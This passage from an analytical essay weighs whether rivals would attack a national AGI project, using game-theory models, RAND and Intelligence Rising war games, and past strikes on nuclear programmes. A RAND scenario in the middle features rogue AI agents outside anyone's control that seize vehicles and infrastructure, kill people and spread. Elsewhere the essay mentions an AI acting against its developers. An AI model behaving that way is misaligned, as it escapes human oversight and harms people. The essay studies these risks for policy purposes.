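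Hardening means burying, dispersing or guarding the sites and keeping spare capacity elsewhere, which takes years. Between the announcement and the end of that work, the rival faces the middle row of the table and knows that its chance of success is about to fall. This is the commitment problem again on a smaller scale, because the United States can't promise to stay vulnerable while it builds. Hardening before the announcement may not solve this, because the construction may give the project away. If the construction raised *q* only from 0.3 to 0.35, the gain from attacking would be 17.5 and the rival would attack before the hardening had done any good. Governments would probably cause less alarm by gradually protecting ordinary commercial data centres, for ordinary reasons, long before they had a national project.

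The example also assumes that a successful attack stops the project for good. An attack that only delays it is worth much less, because *s* is the chance that the rival avoids the loss, not the chance that the attack destroys its target. Suppose a strike has a 50 percent chance of destroying the main sites, but the United States rebuilds them in two years. If the delay has a 40 percent chance of sparing the rival the loss, perhaps because the rival catches up or reaches an agreement in the meantime, *s* is only 0.2. The gain after the announcement falls to 10, and the rival does not attack.

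The attacker could strike again each time the Americans rebuilt. But if each strike has a 20 percent chance of escalating, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of three will. The expected loss from three strikes is about 42, and the attacker would gain at most 50 even if they were certain to work. An attack might also raise *q*, since the United States would have more reason to use a finished system against a country that had bombed it.

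A delay would most help a rival that is close behind, because a few months might put it in the lead. That rival is also less likely to be desperate. Russia, which has little prospect of catching up, would need to stop the project or delay it until something else changed.

The inequality compares attacking only with doing nothing, but the rival could also steal the work, negotiate or race. If any of these offers a fair chance of avoiding the loss, attacking has to be better than that option as well as better than waiting. The inequality also puts war and subordination on one scale. A leader who thought nuclear war much worse than living under American dominance might set *C* at 150, which would raise the expected cost to 31, enough to prevent an attack in every row.

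### Why two RAND researchers expect no attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the most systematic attempt to judge these quantities for AGI. They examined the political consequences if rapid technical progress continued, without judging whether it would. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

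The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. The first is the kind of shift in power that a government expects. For AGI, this depends on how quickly the technology spreads through a country's economy and armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a country that comes second has time to catch up and little reason to fight. If AI systems begin improving themselves and the military balance changes within months, waiting becomes much more dangerous. A lasting first-mover advantage adds to the danger, because the country that comes second might never catch up.

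Another variable is how well the available preventive measures would work. If AGI depends on a few enormous data centres, an attacker has obvious targets. Burdette and Demelash therefore recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant sites, so that no small group of buildings is essential. This is meant to lower *s* in the inequality.

They also consider the downsides of those measures for the attacker, including the danger that a limited strike leads to general war. The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes both war and a future in which a stronger rival makes excessive demands backed by threats. A government that expects to live peacefully with an AGI-armed rival has no reason to attack it, however large the shift in power. Britain would presumably react differently to an American project than China would.

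According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. Leaders would also have to believe that the shift would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force could prevent it, and that the fighting would not escalate into the same ruin they were trying to avoid. In that case, Burdette and Demelash write, leaders "might roll the iron dice". Few governments are likely to hold all of these beliefs at once, which helps explain the low estimate. The estimate covers only war, so it is compatible with a good deal of sabotage on the lower steps of the ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

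Burdette and Demelash also compared motives for attacking, and their result is less comforting for the United States. After working through three scenarios, they concluded that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion. The country that gets AGI first may therefore be more dangerous than the country that fears losing the race. This is plausible because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state that fears a rival's project has to guess. Its new capabilities might also make an attack easier and more likely to succeed.

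The United States could also be the attacker, though the debate over national projects usually casts China in that role. If an American project succeeded, Washington would have to decide what to do about a Chinese project some months behind. Washington might have a stronger motive to attack than China, and better weapons. A Chinese leader who foresaw this would have another reason to act early, so the chance of an American attack after AGI raises *q* before AGI.

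*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives further reasons to expect restraint. Policymakers have no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, and a training run looks much like any other use of computers until the last moment. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and governments might do so again to avoid a decisive disadvantage, especially if they could see a rival's best AI systems improving explosively.

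Disbelief in AGI is therefore a fragile protection against attack. Clark notes that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also make them more willing to attack. A national AGI project would itself help persuade rival leaders, and it would give officials in Beijing who already took AGI seriously a much better argument to put to their superiors.

Uncertainty does not clearly favour either peace or war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the notice of a study of past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they do not know how large or how near the danger is. The inequality also allows either response. A leader who does not know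 whether *q* is 0.1 or 0.7 might treat it as 0.4 and attack, or might wait for better information, which makes sense only as long as an attack would still work later.

### Whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Three decades after setting out the commitment problem, Fearon argued in an essay on AGI that the technology is unlikely to end the mutual vulnerability that nuclear weapons create. In his view, it would not give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's arsenal in one blow, or a perfect defence against the remaining missiles. The essay appears in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, which RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

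Fearon argues that both tasks are extremely complex and that nobody can rehearse them under real conditions. The defender can also respond with decoys, randomised movements, other ways of delivering a bomb, and the isolated command systems that Delaney mentioned. A country with AGI might become far richer and have much better conventional forces, but it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. Fearon worries more that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or run campaigns of subversion that weaken whole societies.

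If Fearon is right, *L* is much smaller than advocates of racing assume, because China would lose wealth and influence but not its independence. Reducing *L* from 100 to 60 in the example lowers the gain after the announcement from 25 to 15, so the rival holds back. His argument also undermines the case for the project, because a country that cannot be conquered has much less reason to race.

A weakness in the argument is that it covers only defences that human planners can describe, and a superintelligent system might find a method of attack that nobody has thought of. But a president would have to order the strike without having tested that method, and even a small failure would mean several destroyed cities. That would take extraordinary confidence in the system, so the testing problem is a stronger objection than the list of countermeasures.

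Karl Mueller, one of the RAND analysts who criticised MAIM, argues in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders think AGI could do, rather than on what it could actually do. Even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, the fear of one could still cause a preventive attack. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state that believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon's reasons can keep the peace only if governments find them convincing, and an American government that had just justified a huge programme by promising military dominance would have difficulty convincing its rivals.

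Mueller sorts the ways of preventing an attack into three groups. A state can protect its project by hardening it, hiding it, or making it quick to repair, so that an attack looks unlikely to work. It can threaten retaliation. It can also offer reassurance and rewards that make leaving the project alone more attractive. In the inequality, protection lowers *s*, retaliation raises *r* or *C*, and reassurance lowers *q*.

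Retaliation is the least dependable of these against sabotage. Everyone would know about a large missile attack, but cyberattacks, assassinations and apparent industrial accidents may leave doubt about who was responsible. Threatening to retaliate does little to deter a state that expects to stay hidden, and a threat of war over a spoiled training run is hard to believe. A government that relies on retaliation may therefore prevent missile strikes but still suffer repeated sabotage.

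The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be more stable. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives when states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed is destabilising because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security.

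Fearon's and Powell's theory gives a second reason for Brundage's conclusion, since a fast shift in power is harder to offset with concessions. Kreps is right that in the very fastest cases a rival would have no time to attack. But no government could count on finishing that quickly, and a project planned for three months that took two years would have all the dangers of a slow one. Transparency is also unlikely in a race, especially from a national project that keeps its work secret.

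### Race, restraint or sabotage

Whether states end up in this position depends partly on whether they race at all. Several writers have modelled that choice as a game between the United States and China. Their results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the writers assign different values to winning.

In Katzke and Futerman's model, two countries each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each receives 10, and if both build, each receives 1. If only one builds, it receives 2 and the other receives 0. (The payoffs in their printed table match their argument only if the column country's payoff comes first in each cell.) A country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back (10 rather than 2), but prefers to build if it expects the other to build (1 rather than 0). This trust dilemma therefore has two Nash equilibria, both holding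 back and both building, in which neither country can do better by changing its own choice alone.

With these payoffs, if *t* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*t* and building is worth 1 + *t*, so holding back is better whenever *t* is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back.

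The result depends mostly on the low payoff for building alone. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they think a country that won the race would probably face war or lose control of its system, and that even if it kept control, the system would concentrate enough power to threaten the country's democracy. A reader who thinks an American monopoly would be safe and beneficial might set the payoff at 12, and then each country would want to build whatever the other did.

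Formal models also show how a state could rationally race toward something it considers an existential danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of Chinese development to 5 percent would reverse the decision. The models rely on inspections because, under their assumptions, no realistic promise between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, which is another form of the commitment problem.

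In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the value of winning as a variable and examine how it affects the result. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to get AGI receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*, as the technology spreads. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.

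A country that accelerates while the other does not therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would prefer to go slowly together. If *c* is larger, both going slowly is also an equilibrium, and the difficulty is reaching it.

With illustrative values of 100 for *A*, 20 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the gain from accelerating alone is 24. The table shows one country's payoff in each outcome when the shared cost is low and when it is high, alongside the payoffs in the trust dilemma. The units differ, so only the order within each column matters.

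| Outcome | Katzke and Futerman | Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 15 | Abraham and colleagues, *c* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| This country races alone | 2 | 69 | 44 |
| Both race | 1 | 45 | 20 |
| This country holds back alone | 0 | 21 | −4 |

When the cost is high, the outcomes rank in the same order as in the trust dilemma. The two papers therefore differ much less than their titles suggest. Katzke and Futerman assume that the shared danger is large compared with the prize, while Abraham and colleagues treat this as what governments have to agree on.

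Abraham and colleagues also assume that *B* is positive, so the loser of the race still benefits from AGI. Someone who expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage would reject this. If losing were worth −100, the gain from accelerating alone would rise to 60, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma even at the high cost. So the belief most likely to make a rival attack is also the one most likely to make it race. Restraint would be stable only if the shared danger were even greater.

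In a version with repeated rounds, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Joint restraint is stable if the interim income a country would lose by accelerating alone is greater than its net gain from the race multiplied by the odds that AGI arrives in that round (the chance that it arrives divided by the chance that it doesn't). At the low cost, the net gain is 9. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, a loss of just over 1 in interim income is enough to discourage acceleration. At 50 percent, the loss must be more than 9. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, which is also when a rival would have most reason to consider force.

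Neither of these models gives countries the option to attack. They treat war only as a consequence of racing, which Abraham and colleagues include in the shared cost and Katzke and Futerman include in the poor payoff for winning. Abraham and colleagues also assume that each government sets the pace of development in its country. This assumption fits a national project better than a private race, in which a government may be unable to slow its own companies.

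Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does make sabotage a choice. In his simplest game, the United States and China each move once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. He sets the game up as a prisoner's dilemma, so each country does better by sabotaging the other whether or not the other cooperates. The result would change if a government expected the harm from retaliation or escalation to outweigh the benefit of damaging its rival, as it well might with a missile strike. The prisoner's dilemma assumption is much more reasonable for cheap, deniable interference. Since both countries sabotage each other in this game, the laggard's fear of losing the race is not needed to explain the sabotage.

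Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. He finds conditions in which the two countries might cooperate only when he includes accumulating dangers such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AGI to others. Like the shared cost *c*, these dangers fall on the winner as well as the loser. Danger that falls only on the loser gives both countries more reason to race and to attack.

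## What players did in war games and policy exercises

Formal modelers assume a government's payoffs and deduce what it should do. In a war game, people play the officials and make the decisions, usually with little time and poor information. RAND has run a series of short crisis exercises about AGI, and researchers connected with Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University have run a longer role-playing game called Intelligence Rising.

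### A Chinese project seen from Washington

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of RAND's "Two Moonshots" scenario, in which the national AGI project is Chinese. Each run begins with American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. That is about twice the Manhattan Project's peak-year cost, scaled to today's American economy. In the second turn, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

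The players have to advise the president on how to respond. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a companion report on another scenario, describes the format RAND uses throughout the series. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours without preparation, the crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and notetakers record the arguments. According to Girven, who works on the series, the team held 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year.

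Players in Two Moonshots first questioned whether China could meet its deadline and whether the American company really had AGI. Many recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American work, and some looked for ways to give the laboratories sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to accelerate American progress or counter China's. Those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. RAND's summary of the results does not mention sabotage, though "countering" China's progress could mean anything from export controls to hacking.

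The players disagreed most about whether the first country to get AGI would keep its advantage. Those who expected a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action. Players' views on this also affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding, quoted by Clark, that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring decisive, lasting advantages.

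The aggressive options would also have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Officials who think they have only weeks may skip the reviews that normally slow them down, so the institutional caution Delaney expected could fail when it was most needed.

The players' sense of how much time they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Someone who pictures a system that will soon outclass every military can't wait for better intelligence, as they could if they pictured a very capable office worker. Chinese officials reading the USCC commissioners' two-part definition would have to guess which of these Washington was trying to build.

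Two Moonshots comes close to testing how a rival would react to a national AGI project, but with the United States as the rival. The players' first instinct was often to build faster. It is hard to tell how much of their alarm came from the Chinese government's involvement, because no comparison run had a Chinese company spending the same money with the same deadline. The players' problem also changes in the second turn, when an American company may already have AGI and they also have a lead to protect.

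### Attacks by the side in second place

Players of the simulation game Intelligence Rising attacked AI projects. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had eight to 12 players in four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

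A turn covers about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research effort, without knowing what the others will do. Teams may keep their actions secret. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, considering each team's military, cyber and "soft" power and rolling dice where the result is uncertain. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI. A team that develops it rolls again to find out whether it is safe.

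In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching this point. Each side was usually a government and its country's companies, and either could be the attacker. In one typical case, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is pursuing the technology and launch a joint cyber operation to stop or steal the work. Conflicts late in the game sometimes involved troops or autonomous weapons, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that military conflict never improved the ending.

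They do not give a count of these attacks. They write in their executive summary that races "often" end with the loser using military action, which sounds more frequent than "quite a few games". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments falling behind "sometimes" use military action. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on memory and, in some cases, on reports they had written for clients.

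Theft was more common than attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all the games. Players also seemed to regard cyberattacks as a smaller breach of international norms than military force, which fits the lower steps of the MAIM ladder. Yet the facilitators found that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up arms. They suggest this may be because everyone can see an army growing, whereas a team can build cyber power in secret. Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming is consistent with that explanation.

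Players rarely used much military force until the endgame, when one side was about to deploy its system. Before that, they used it mostly over Taiwan. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade the island and seize its leading chip factories. In Two Moonshots, where the players had just learned that a project was starting, they talked a good deal about investment and negotiation. The games suggest that rivals start racing when a project begins and attack when it nears success. If so, an announcement would be less dangerous in itself than the last months before the system was ready.

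Private companies could also provoke an attack. When both governments mostly left AI to the private sector, American companies tended to get ahead and neglect safety, which sometimes provoked China to respond violently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that China was more likely to use force when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were cutting corners on safety. In such a game, the US government might have made an attack less likely by taking over the companies and slowing them down.

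Intelligence Rising's facilitators think nationalisation solved the problem of coordinating competing developers better than anything else, especially when international agreements supported it. But governments usually tried to nationalise companies or form partnerships with them late in the game, when tensions were already high, so the games do not isolate the effect of government control. Agreements also sometimes collapsed because a team secretly broke its promise, and fighting followed. The games give some reason to fear the final stage of any close race, but much less reason to think that rivals would attack a national project and leave a private one alone.

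The rules may also encourage fighting at the end. The game finishes soon after someone develops the most advanced AI, so a team that attacks on the last turn does not have to live through ten years of retaliation. Players may therefore give too little weight to the consequences of a wider war. They also took other risks that real governments might not. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game and many of the players worked in AI governance or were training to. Teams may have kept going because it is hard to stop when a rival is close behind, or because players who had spent hours on the game wanted to see how it ended.

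### When nobody knows who did it

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario concerns a cyberattack on the United States rather than an attack on an AI project, but it tests how players respond when they do not know who is responsible, and covert sabotage depends on that uncertainty. In the scenario, attackers have taken control of vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

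Smith and colleagues describe four runs with 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In every run, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
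| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

The players recognised that they could not mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while working closely with it to contain a rogue AI. They also leaned toward more aggressive measures because they were uncertain about further attacks.

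A government whose AGI project suffered a mysterious failure would face a similar choice. A ruined training run might have been caused by Chinese hackers, a Russian operation designed to look Chinese, a disgruntled engineer, a software bug, or an AI system that had begun acting against its developers. If the United States blamed China for what was really a loss of control, it would threaten the government whose help it needed most. It might also share sensitive information with a saboteur if it mistook sabotage for a loss of control.

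This is a serious problem for MAIM, which depends on covert sabotage serving as a warning without provoking retaliation. A saboteur wants to stay hidden to avoid retaliation, but the warning can only work if the victim knows who sent it and why. A country that has announced its readiness to sabotage dangerous projects may also be blamed for accidents it didn't cause.

A ruined training run would probably put leaders under less pressure than the attack in Robot Insurgency did, because it would kill nobody, the public might never hear of it, and investigators could take months. The government might also choose a response that made sense whoever was responsible. The players favoured several such measures, including stronger cyberdefences and the isolation of data centres that might be compromised. If those data centres belonged to the AGI project, isolating them would delay it further. A small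 act of sabotage that resembled a loss of control could therefore do far more damage through the government's response than it did directly.

### What a game can establish

Smith and colleagues use RAND's exercises to find out which factors matter in a problem that nobody yet understands well, and how those factors are related. RAND does not present the exercises as forecasts. The games bring out options that a theorist might overlook, such as giving companies classified data. They also reveal conditions that make players more willing to take risks, such as believing that a first-mover advantage will last. And they show that the same event can lead to opposite policies when people interpret it differently, which a single game is enough to establish.

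How often players attacked in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising does not show how likely an attack on a real project would be. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, and wrote up the results with a colleague who had led the interviews. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions, and they compared notes between games, so the 43 results are not independent. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be, though events later turned out closer to the game than to their forecasts. Many groups had chosen to play because they were already interested in AI strategy or AI risk. RAND's series had more officials but few runs of each scenario, and Smith and colleagues say that more runs are needed before judging which policies are best.

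A designer's theory can also affect the result by being built into the game's rules. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of Intelligence Rising in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players' decision is evidence about how people like them behave, but the increased risk of invasion was the moderator's judgment. A different moderator might have decided that China would respond by subsidizing its own chipmakers.

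The games are better evidence of how the American government would act than of how the Chinese government would. Two of the four groups in Robot Insurgency included current or former senior officials playing roles they had experience in, so their arguments may resemble those in a real meeting. Nobody plays China in RAND's two scenarios, because the designers wrote its moves in advance. Intelligence Rising does have a Chinese team, but its players came mostly from Europe and the United States. They portrayed the Chinese government as fairly consistent, at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and closely allied with its companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing presidents of different parties, so they probably did no better at playing Chinese leaders.

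## How states have responded to rivals' weapons programmes

Since 1941, many governments have had to decide whether to attack another country's nuclear programme. Unlike players in a war game, they would have had to live through any war they started. Their decisions are the best available guide to how a rival might treat a national AGI project, although AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that limit the comparison.

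### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. (Sarah Kreps later argued that a faster AGI race might be more stable.) Their statistical analysis found three conditions that made these decisions more likely: the two states had fought before, the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, and the two had divergent foreign policy interests.

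The link with earlier fighting is statistically clear, but its size is uncertain. The coefficient is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same figures. This rules out a calculation error but does not test the historical judgments behind the data, such as when a government's interest in attacking was serious enough to count.

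In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann finds that states have targeted nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, mostly during ongoing wars. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) found only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

States have more often planned attacks without carrying them out. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear facility, at Dimona, in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. William Perry, the American secretary of defense during the 1994 crisis over North Korea's programme, later said that the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop it. A diplomatic agreement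 ended the crisis for a time.

It is unclear how much fear of the consequences restrained these governments. In the 2010 study, the prospect of military retaliation or foreign condemnation did not make states noticeably less willing to strike. Yet Fuhrmann describes cases in which both seem to have mattered. Washington held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", and Israel then bombed it alone. Perhaps such risks deter governments that are only moderately afraid of a rival's programme. None of the targets in the 2010 study could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so its result on retaliation is a poor guide to how China would weigh an attack on the United States.

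A government's response also depends on what it can observe of a rival's weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro predict that a state will sometimes attack a country that is not arming. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits this prediction, since the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme.

The risk of preventive conflict also depends on the balance of power between the two states. According to *Unfair Fights*, a study of such conflict over nuclear programmes, the risk is greatest when a dominant state confronts a weak but rising one, because the dominant state can be more confident of winning and expects to lose less in a war. A rising state that is already nearly as powerful as its rival is in less danger.

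A Chinese or Russian attack on an American AGI project would therefore be unusual, because the attacker would be weaker than its target or at best its equal. The target would also be a democracy, whereas in Fuhrmann's survey every strike on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy. However, China and the United States do meet the condition of earlier conflict, since they fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge.

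### Attacks on states without nuclear weapons

During the Second World War, the Allies knew that German physicists were working on uranium and wanted heavy water, which slows neutrons in a reactor. The Allies did not know how close Germany was to a bomb. Germany's only source of heavy water was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. A British commando raid failed in 1942, but Norwegian saboteurs wrecked the plant's heavy water equipment in February 1943. The Germans had it working again within months. That November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant, which, by Fuhrmann's account, delayed production by a few more months. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry.

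The Allies needed repeated attacks to cut off the supply, even though it came from a single plant. Germany tried to save the material but did not expand its bomb programme. After the war, Allied investigators found that German scientists had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, so the attacks had delayed a weapon that was far from complete. The Allies could not have known this, and because they were already at war with Germany, they had little to lose by escalating.

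#### Osirak and the Iraqi bomb

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in June 1981. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, was monitoring it. But Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed Saddam Hussein would use it to build nuclear bombs. The raid destroyed the reactor and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

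Supporters of the raid consider it a lasting success. The journalist Jeffrey Goldberg wrote in 2010 that it had halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out" (quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva). A more modest case for the raid draws on Fuhrmann and Kreps, who note that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, which made the plutonium route much harder, and Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

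Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, argues instead in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that the raid on Osirak led Iraq to pursue a bomb with much more focus and determination. She cites evidence that Iraq had wanted the reactor for training and know-how, and did not intend to produce plutonium for weapons there. In her account, Iraq was close to succeeding when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the effort.

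Goldberg's claim cannot be literally true, because Iraq had a large secret weapons programme by 1991. It is harder to say how much of that programme the raid caused. Iraq was fighting Iran for most of the 1980s and might have sought a bomb even without the raid, perhaps with the help of a working reactor. But the raid gave Iraq a strong reason to hide its work and divide it among several sites. In 1991, American bombers missed some of those sites because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

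Braut-Hegghammer thinks the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country that has just begun may find rebuilding too expensive. Syria is a plausible example, since it bulldozed the remains of its reactor after the Israeli raid of 2007. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have more reason to push for rebuilding. Results are mixed for countries in between. If this pattern holds for AI, an attack on the United States, which has the most experienced developers, would be more likely to strengthen its commitment to its programme than to end it.

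#### Stuxnet

The first attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010 and most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while showing the operators normal readings. Its designers evidently knew in detail which controllers the plant used and how the Iranians had arranged the centrifuges.

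The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in late 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Some American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by up to two years, but outside experts were more sceptical, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Iran replaced the machines, expanded enrichment and built up its own hacking forces. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on US banks that began in 2011.

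Stuxnet is evidence for the lower steps of the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because powerful states sabotaged a project they feared and no war followed. But the sabotage worked only as long as Iranian engineers blamed their equipment, so it could not also serve as a warning.

#### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than news coverage suggested. Their reasons were that Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war and that Iran had spread its programme over many sites. The first reason weakened in 2024, when the two countries openly exchanged strikes. Despite the dispersal, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in about a week later.

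The attackers knew a great deal about their targets. The three sites the United States bombed, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, were part of Iran's declared programme and under IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent needed for weapons. But Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said on 17 June that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

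The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* sets out what the American and Israeli strikes destroyed and what may have survived.

| Part of the programme | Damage | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | Strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 running at Natanz and Fordow | Nearly 4,000 that were not running, and any at undeclared sites |
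| Uranium milling | Only mill probably destroyed | Earlier stocks of milled uranium |
| Conversion to gas for enrichment | Only plant destroyed | Iran could build a covert replacement |
| Highly enriched uranium | Most of it trapped underground at Isfahan | Enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment |
| Conversion to uranium metal | Main plant destroyed | Laboratories elsewhere |
| Expertise | Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 scientists | Other trained scientists |

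The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that threats and acts of aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (Associated Press, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*, 2026). Inspectors visited nearly all the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. By the end of February, the agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was.

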